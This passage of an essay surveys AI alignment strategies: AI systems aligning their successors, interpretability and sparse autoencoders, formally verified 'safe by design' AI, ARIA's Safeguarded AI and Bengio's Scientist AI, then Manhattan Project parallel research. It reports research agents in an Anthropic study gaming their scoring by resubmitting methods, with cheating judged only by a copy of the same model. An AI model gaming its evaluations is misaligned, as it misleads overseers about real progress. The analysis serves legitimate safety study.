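In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. OpenAI's team had planned a similar step, in which one system helps to align its successor. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so 65% may overstate how well aligned the model was.

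OpenAI, meanwhile, had set new deadlines. In October 2025 Altman predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were now using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

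OpenAI's goal has also become broader. In 2023 it wanted an automated alignment researcher, and now it wants an automated AI researcher that can also work on alignment. It expects to have one eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving alignment. Such a system would also speed up capabilities research, so it would help control catch up only if it sped up alignment research more.

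OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace. The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Chen and colleagues describe one way alignment could fall behind. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took half an hour. But more serious faults may appear only when a model works for days on end, and then every experiment would take much longer, adding to the serial time that alignment research needs.

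### Trusting the automated researcher

The obvious objection to this direction is that it is circular, because people need a trustworthy AI system to do the research that is supposed to tell them how to make one. Soares and Fallenstein raised a similar worry in their 2014 agenda.

Supporters reply that the first automated researcher doesn't have to be superhuman. People can check a system of roughly human ability with existing methods, then use it to help check a slightly more capable successor, and so on. They also don't have to trust a researcher to trust a result they can verify. In the Anthropic study, a separate program scored the trained models on test questions the agents could not see, so even a dishonest agent would have found it hard to get a good score without improving the model.

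The most detailed criticism of this reply comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if the first system is not plotting against its overseers. Nobody can safely put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests. They must then judge how much that evidence reveals about the system's behaviour in real use, a kind of judgement people often get wrong. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

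Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a new system is dangerous, and ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the danger. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 5%, more than 8,000 times as high. Copies of one AI system share weights and training, so Bowkis and colleagues expect research by these copies to have more errors in common than research by different people.

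The Anthropic study had this weakness on a small scale. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the research agents, approved their code and reviewed suspected cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, most of which involved agents resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The rate is low, but it includes only cheating that a copy of the same model recognised.

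Taking small steps doesn't remove the problem either, because it makes each judgement easier but requires more of them. If people are right about each new system 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, they have about a 60% chance of getting through ten generations. At 99%, the chance is about 90%.

The reply to the circularity objection is therefore convincing for known faults with good tests, but much weaker for faults that nobody has thought to test for and for the final decision that a new system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues do not rule out automation. They suggest, for example, testing agents on completed research projects whose results the agents have never seen, so that people can compare the agents' judgements with known answers.

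### An "MRI for AI"

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an answer. Researchers look for patterns in the network's internal numbers that match concepts or steps of reasoning people can understand. If this works, people can check a model without relying on its behaviour or its written reasoning.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared the ideal to a hospital scan that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and other problems. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He feared this would be too late, because AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as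 2026 or 2027. The Federation of American Scientists warned policymakers about the same gap in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The 2027 goal seems to be based more on when people might need the method than on when Amodei expected it to mature.

He had some reasons for optimism. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts, which they call features, in Claude 3 Sonnet. They could also strengthen individual features, and when they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They had traced some short chains of reasoning too. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. In another exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability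 tools.

But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

Amodei did not ask anyone to commit to this approach, and he opposed requiring companies to scan their models because the methods were too undeveloped for lawmakers to specify what companies should do. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, and he wanted governments to restrict chip exports to China, partly so that democracies could use some of their lead to give interpretability more time. Anthropic was also working on automated researchers, so it was not relying on interpretability alone.

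### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

Much of this optimism depended on a technique called the sparse autoencoder. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three concepts as pairs of numbers: cats as (1, 0), law as (−0.5, 0.87) and music as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so its value alone doesn't identify the concept, but the two values together identify it if only one concept is present.

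A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such patterns without anyone telling it what they are. It converts the layer's numbers, *x*, into a much longer list, *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list. In a common version, the entries of *f* can't be negative, and training minimises

|*x* − rebuilt *x*|² + λ × (sum of the entries of *f*).

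The first part penalises poor rebuilding, and the second penalises using too many entries. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry of *f* will then stand for one concept. The formula doesn't guarantee this, and nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts to check the entries against.

In March 2025, the month before Amodei's essay, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a practical test of sparse autoencoders. They compared them with linear probes, a much simpler method, for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data. A linear probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the weights using examples labelled as harmful or harmless.

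The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single entry from the sparse autoencoder could not learn even the training examples. One that used about 20 entries learned them but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave them the numbers rebuilt by the autoencoder instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding useful information.

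The team decided to put less weight on sparse autoencoder research and explore other directions. It kept the autoencoders as a tool, partly because they had helped find accidental differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could do that job about as well. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

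In February 2026 a separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, reached a similar result in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data with known features and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from what happens inside a language model, but a method that misses most features in a controlled test is a doubtful basis for a scan meant to find most problems.

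Linear probes can't fully replace sparse autoencoders, because somebody has to label examples of a problem before training a probe to detect it. Sparse autoencoders appealed to researchers partly because they might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

### Nanda's pragmatic approach

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, once shared the hope that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards. He argued against it in his 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He first wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception, but later corrected it because Amodei's essay does not explicitly go that far. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself a convert to probes and said people needed a portfolio of methods. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised Nanda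 as believing that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It would work on problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on concrete test tasks. It would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and develop new ones only when those failed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers were studying whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. Simple adjustments to the model's internal numbers worked better than more complex techniques.

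The new approach also has critics. One commenter on the team's post argued that people can seldom predict what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin might have achieved less if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, another critic argues that researchers who focus on raising a test score will stop trying to understand the model. The critic's example is a tool that describes a model's internal state in words but can invent thoughts the model never had.

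These are fair warnings about deadlines too, since a deadline encourages people to choose work that will show results in time. But the Google DeepMind team also learned from test tasks that its favourite method was disappointing. Researchers had been improving sparse autoencoders mainly by getting them to rebuild a model's numbers more accurately with fewer entries, which didn't show whether the results were useful for anything else.

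By late 2026, interpretability had produced useful answers to narrow questions. For example, tests found little hidden reasoning in DiffusionGemma. But as far as the public evidence shows, no method can reliably detect most problems in a leading model. Anthropic still has time to meet its goal, but Amodei's essay does not specify which problems count or how often a method has to find them, so people may disagree about whether the company has succeeded. The need for interpretability has also grown, because the written reasoning of some leading models has become less informative.

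Google DeepMind could move away from sparse autoencoders within months because no product or outside company depended on them, whereas an electricity company could not easily replace a reactor. OpenAI could drop its Superalignment team just as easily, and disbanded it before anyone knew whether its approach would work.

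## Programmes for AI that is safe by design

OpenAI and Anthropic set their deadlines for controlling and understanding the kind of AI they were already building. Some researchers think that no amount of later work will make this kind safe enough, and that people should build a different kind instead. These researchers come closest to making the full case for early commitment, because they say what to commit to.

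### "The only path to controllable AGI"

In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that people should run powerful AI only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets human requirements. MIRI also looked for mathematical foundations in its 2014 agenda, but Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do most of the mathematics.

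Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, developers would first train a neural network to do a task, as they do now. AI tools would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary program code and write a proof that the code met the requirements. The chips that run AI would check the proof and would not run code without one. The finished programs would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. They don't expect this to make AI slower, because they think neural networks are special for how well they learn, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, other code can run it just as efficiently.

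People would not have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because proofs are easy to check. A checker for the Metamath library of formal mathematics needs only about 300 lines of code. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but dividing the problem into parts makes the search much easier. With two choices at each step, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs have about two million between them.

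Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* described a demonstration that he called a toy example. An automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers, and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. His team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. A language model has learned far more than addition, and for much of it, such as judging whether an apology sounds sincere, nobody can say exactly what a proof should establish. Turning a whole language model into code would also require much better interpretability methods than researchers have now.

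Tegmark and Omohundro base the word "only" on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a statement has a proof if it is true in every case the starting assumptions allow. A computer has a finite number of states, so they argue that if no proof exists that a system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a very capable AI system might find it.

This argument applies to a system that somebody has described completely. Even then, a proof of safety may exist that nobody has found, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe. A proof also covers only what the description includes, and most of the harm people worry about would happen outside the computer.

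### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In May 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
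- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Under this proposal, developers could keep using a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier approved its actions before they took effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for dangerous systems. They give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even this conclusion is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over that distance. Testers would need about three million clean miles to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per million miles. For a limit of one failure per billion miles,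 they would need about three billion clean miles, and other drivers might behave differently by then.

A proof can establish a very low risk without any such test. Suppose a drone starts 20 metres from a cliff. Each second, it moves one metre further away with probability 2/3, or the wind pushes it one metre closer with probability 1/3. These probabilities are the world model. The specification requires the chance of ever hitting the cliff to be below one in a million.

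The verifier can't examine every possible flight, so it uses a score for each position. At a distance of *d* metres, the score is (1/2)ᵈ, which is 1 at the cliff and halves with every metre. One second later, the average score is

2/3 × (1/2)ᵈ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/2)ᵈ,

the same as before. Because the score is never negative and its average never rises, the chance of ever reaching a score of 1 can't be greater than the starting score. At 20 metres that is 1 in 1,048,576, so the drone meets the specification.

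Now suppose that the world model is wrong on 1% of flights because of storms, and that a drone in a storm hits the cliff one time in ten. The real risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1,

or about one in a thousand. This is a thousand times the limit in the proof, although the proof contains no mistake.

| Proven risk if the model is right | How often the model is wrong | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
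| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 1 in 500,000 |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger achieves almost nothing here, while a better model of the weather helps a great deal.

Errors in the model also matter more the longer a system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for *n* steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, that minimum is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The researchers suggest approving systems for limited periods and watching for signs that the model has failed. A drone that detected a storm, for example, could switch to a simple backup controller and land.

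People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that allows for a range of human behaviour, and a verifier that checks the system against all of it. A wider range gives a more reliable guarantee but rules out more actions. If the model allows for pedestrians jumping in front of a self-driving car at any moment, the verifier may never be able to prove that driving is safe.

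The difficulty of writing a specification varies just as much. When an AI system translates a program into another programming language, the main requirement is that both versions do the same thing. Nobody has a comparable definition of harmful advice. A developer could use complaints as a rough measure, but a capable system might learn to prevent complaints without preventing harm.

### Where formal verification runs out

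In his August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology do not have a complete set of rules for the physical world. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very difficult to collect. Dickson was puzzled that advocates of formal verification had mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

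Biology is the clearest example. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to refuse any order that lacks a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of human DNA does, and he thought the necessary quantum chemistry was far beyond what is now possible.

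It would be much easier to build a machine that refuses to make certain known pathogens, because it could check each order against a list. Dalrymple and colleagues include this among the simpler projects to start with. But a list would not stop someone from ordering a new pathogen, the case in which help from a very capable AI system would be most dangerous.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes another objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and a specification can require the system to stay within them. But they concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about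 human cells. This is close to Dickson's point about starting conditions.

Even proofs about computers depend on physical assumptions. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In one kind of attack, a program reads the same part of a computer's memory repeatedly until bits in neighbouring parts change. A correct proof about the software can fail to protect against this, because the proof holds only if memory keeps what programs store there.

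Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's essay. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points and accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected people to face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems to become much better at mathematics. Events since then support his expectation about mathematics. Better mathematics makes proofs easier to produce, but Dickson was mainly worried about missing facts.

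Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general objection that the world is too complicated to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, they say, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This works for storms, if somebody has estimated how often they happen, but not for a danger nobody has thought of.

They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker only has to understand the world well enough to make one plan work, and can adjust the plan along the way. A verifier has to rule out every unacceptable outcome in advance, which could take a far better model.

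Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs requires people to write those assumptions down. A regulator can challenge a written assumption, such as how often storms occur, more easily than one hidden in a neural network's training data.

### Britain's £59 million test

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has tried to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The original plan, which its first director, David Dalrymple, set out in early 2024, had three strands. The first would create mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. In the second, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. In the third, other teams would apply that AI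 to problems such as running electricity grids and designing clinical trials.

A gatekeeper would check an AI system's output before anyone acted on it. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the non-profit was supposed to develop, so ARIA would probably reject every application. When the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, Dalrymple quickly agreed.

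ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, although it let existing projects finish. It said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. This undermines the original plan, because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from people who use an equally capable model without a gatekeeper.

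Dalrymple later became an adviser, and his colleague Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann explained in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers now looked less likely to come in time. The programme would instead help society withstand attacks and accidents, for example by making critical software more secure. It now has two parts, tools and applications, and will end in late 2027.

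The new direction has a strong precedent in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme used formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and the verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Writing proofs for larger systems had always taken a great deal of work, but Ammann expects AI to greatly reduce that work.

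ARIA's results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects at several universities, and some of these projects had ended by September 2026. One active team, at the University of Birmingham, is working on supermartingale certificates, a more general version of the drone's score. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. By late 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was accepting proposals for secure software on a rolling basis, with work in eight-week stages and a separate team attacking each finished system. It had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity funding call.

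ARIA had good reasons for each change, and by funding the work in stages it avoided spending £18 million on something it no longer needed. But less than two years after publishing its plan, it had to abandon a central part because general-purpose AI had improved quickly. A government that had required developers to build around the 2024 plan would have found it much harder to make such a change.

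The programme also depends more on today's AI than it did at first. It uses AI agents to write software and proofs, and Ammann acknowledges that the benefit will partly depend on how reliable and well aligned those agents are. A checker can reject an agent's false proof, but if an agent helps write a specification that leaves out something important, people have to notice the omission. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

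### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wants to change what an AI system is trained to do. In 2025 he and other researchers proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. That June he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea with about $30 million in donations.

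A Scientist AI would have two parts. One would propose theories that could explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories. Suppose a factory wants to know whether a new process is safe. One theory, with a probability of 95%, puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000. A rival theory, with a probability of 5%, puts it at 1 in 10. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report a risk of 1 in 10,000. A system that weighed both would report

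0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1,

or about 1 in 200. The difference comes almost entirely from the less likely theory, which a system that simply learned to give its best guess might ignore.

The same calculation could protect people from other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that its action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, Bengio's system would learn the world model from data and track the uncertainty in that model.

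No computer can weigh every possible theory about the world. Bengio's approach, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, is to train neural networks to pick theories roughly in proportion to their probability. The estimates should improve with more computing power. Researchers have used such networks to work out which variables in a small set cause changes in others. Bengio and his colleagues have also derived mathematical limits on the risk of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. These limits assume that the system considers the true theory, so they could fail if it doesn't, as the drone's proof did in a storm.

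The 2025 proposal was a research plan and did not report a working Scientist AI. Nobody has shown that the method works at close to the scale of a frontier model, so there is too little evidence to justify committing the field to it.

The predictor's lack of goals might also be hard to preserve. A user could ask which action is most likely to produce a certain result, take that action, describe what happened and ask again. Together, the user and the predictor would then behave much like an agent. Developers would have to restrict the system's use as well as its training.

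### Holding other designs back

As with readable reasoning, a company that accepts a safer but costlier design could lose business to its rivals. Hatfield-Dodds supports building verified software with AI, but thinks it would be uncompetitive as a replacement for general-purpose AI. Some advocates therefore want governments to restrict the alternatives. In his talk, Tegmark proposed banning AGI that lacks a quantitative safety guarantee, much as countries ban the sale of medicines without one.

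Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made a more detailed proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. An international institution would have a monopoly on developing advanced AI, and member states would ban everyone else from very large training runs. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ computing operations per run, which the consortium would lower as algorithms improved.

Inside the consortium, researchers would restrict today's method of training models that nobody understands. They would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make their design safer and easier to interpret. If they could prove that a system was safe, they would slowly make it more capable; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

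Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures. They also warn that if the consortium found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, other people could apply the method to larger models and make those more dangerous. Concentrating safety research in one place could also reduce the variety of ideas, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

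MAGIC is less risky than committing to one untested design, because it would wait for a breakthrough and not put a failed design into use. But the ban would have to last as long as the research took, or indefinitely if no safe design appeared. Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether such a long ban is politically feasible.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks for a smaller change in technology. He wants governments to prevent AI from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which might have one or two of these properties. A system that designs medicines better than any person, for example, would not also need to run a business or act without supervision. People already know how to build some such tools. But nobody knows exactly where the limits should be, and developers could combine several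 permitted tools into something close to the system Aguirre wants to ban.

### More than one path

The claim that there is only one path has not held up well, even among its supporters. Eight months after making it, Tegmark and Omohundro co-signed the paper in which Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach "may not be the only route" to a quantitative guarantee. One alternative is to extract an understandable set of rules from a trained AI system and prove that those rules are safe, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect this would often be harder, since the rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But they say only experiments can settle which approach is easier for a given task, and they recommend pursuing a range of methods, including ordinary testing.

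The researchers also disagree about what is wrong with today's AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace neural networks in deployed systems, whereas a gatekeeper could work with them. Bengio would keep neural networks but remove their goals, and Aguirre is more concerned about how many powerful abilities a system combines. A developer who accepted that today's AI cannot be made safe after it is built would still not know which of these designs to build. On the third premise, people know enough to want some of the properties these researchers describe, such as written assumptions and honest uncertainty, but not enough to choose an architecture for general-purpose AI.

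Governments can make narrower choices with more confidence. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that link power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The rules for this firewall are fairly exact, and earlier military tests suggest that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. A government could require such a firewall now without deciding how anyone should build AGI.

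## Several routes at once: the Manhattan Project

People who want AI that is safe by design disagree about which design to build, and none of them has strong evidence yet. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, faced a similar problem in 1942. They feared that Germany would get the bomb first and did not know which of several methods would work, so they paid for several at once.

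### Five routes to bomb material

An atomic bomb needs a material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Physicists knew of two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so engineers would have to separate it by its slightly lower weight. They would have to make plutonium, a new element, in nuclear reactors, and nobody had yet built a working one.

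In May 1942 a committee of scientists compared plutonium production with three ways of separating uranium. It found no clear front-runner, so it recommended preparing all four methods for full production (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*, an official history). The chemist James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, warned that anyone who dropped a method this early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

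Soon after taking charge that September, General Leslie Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb needed. They said within a factor of ten. If their estimate was 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

In November 1942 the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it, because parts of the test machine kept failing. Scherer (2011) notes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries. Cancelling them made sense given the deadline, but a method's failure under time pressure is weak evidence about its long-run merits.

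Engineers took the other methods straight from the laboratory to full-scale plants, and all of them ran into trouble. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sent charged uranium particles through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more. Its magnet coils shorted out and its vacuum tanks leaked, and in December 1943 Groves shut down the first production line. The gaseous diffusion plant pumped uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules pass through more easily. In early 1944 nobody could yet make a good enough barrier.

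The project got help from thermal diffusion, a method its leaders had earlier passed over, in which the lighter uranium collects near a heat source in a tall column. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy, and in 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using it for a first, slight enrichment. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, about 21 times as many as Abelson's, and gave the contractor 90 days to build it.

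The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* gives the enrichment that each plant reached once all three were working in sequence.

| Route | What went wrong | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Parts failed; cancelled in 1942 | Nothing during the war |
| Thermal diffusion | Passed over in 1942; added in 1944 | First stage, up to 0.9% uranium-235 |
| Gaseous diffusion | No adequate barrier for years | Middle stage, up to 23% |
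| Electromagnetic separation | Repeated breakdowns | Final stage, up to 90% |
| Plutonium from reactors | Could not be used in the planned bomb | Material for the test bomb and the Nagasaki bomb |

Thermal diffusion was a poor method on its own. It used a great deal of power and was far less effective than gaseous diffusion, according to the National Park Service. But it raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.9%, so every kilogram the next plant processed contained 25% more of it. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* points out that the project needed all three plants to make enough material for the one uranium bomb it built during the war.

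Economists had usually described parallel research as a race in which the sponsor eventually picks a winner. Lenfle argues that the project's leaders also moved staff between routes, added a new route and combined competing ones. Chemists similarly studied several ways to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and ended up using three of them for different steps.

Lenfle dates the change from competing methods to combined ones to a crisis in the summer of 1944. But according to Gosling, Groves had already decided in 1943 that gaseous diffusion would supply the electromagnetic plant. We also can't prove that relying on a single method would have failed. In 1942 the scientists considered spending the whole budget on electromagnetic separation, until Conant dissuaded them. With that funding, the method might have produced enough uranium by itself, but this is a risky assumption because the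 equipment had a history of breaking down.

### The failure of the plutonium gun

The project also pursued more than one bomb design. The favourite was a gun that fired one piece of fissile material into another. Los Alamos put most of its effort into a plutonium version, expecting that adapting it for uranium would then take only minor changes. As a backup, Oppenheimer had a small group study implosion, in which explosives surrounding a plutonium core compress it until a chain reaction starts.

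In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium made in a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. The resulting neutrons would set off the chain reaction before the gun could bring the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. In July, after further measurements, the project's leaders gave up on the plutonium gun. They now had no bomb that could use the plutonium, and far too little uranium for the uranium gun, which looked promising.

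Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. He could do this partly because the backup group had already learned a lot, and partly because the uranium gun was far enough along to need less attention. With little extra effort, he also kept open the option of returning to the plutonium gun in case the measurements were wrong. For the next month, staff were to wind down that work so that they could restart it with no more than a month's delay.

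The team tested an implosion bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Without the backup, the project would have had only its uranium bombs. In August 1944, Groves expected one of those within a year and one or two more by the end of 1945.

Spare capacity within a single route helped too. In September 1944 the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, stopped within two days of starting up because it produced xenon, which absorbs neutrons. The chemical company DuPont had installed many extra fuel tubes, although some scientists complained that this was too cautious. Engineers used the extra tubes to raise the reactor's power enough to overcome the xenon.

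### When rival projects pay for themselves

After the war, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, worked out when such apparent duplication makes sense. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended running rival projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. He thought this would help most when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which route was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

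Scherer works through an example from Nelson's 1961 version of the analysis. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of proving a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, and a 60% chance of proving a difficult one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds *n* prototypes at once and then completes one, choosing a good design if it has one.

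The chance that every prototype is difficult is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore

10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ,

and the expected time in months is

40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
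| 3 at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the air force from having to complete a difficult design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three.

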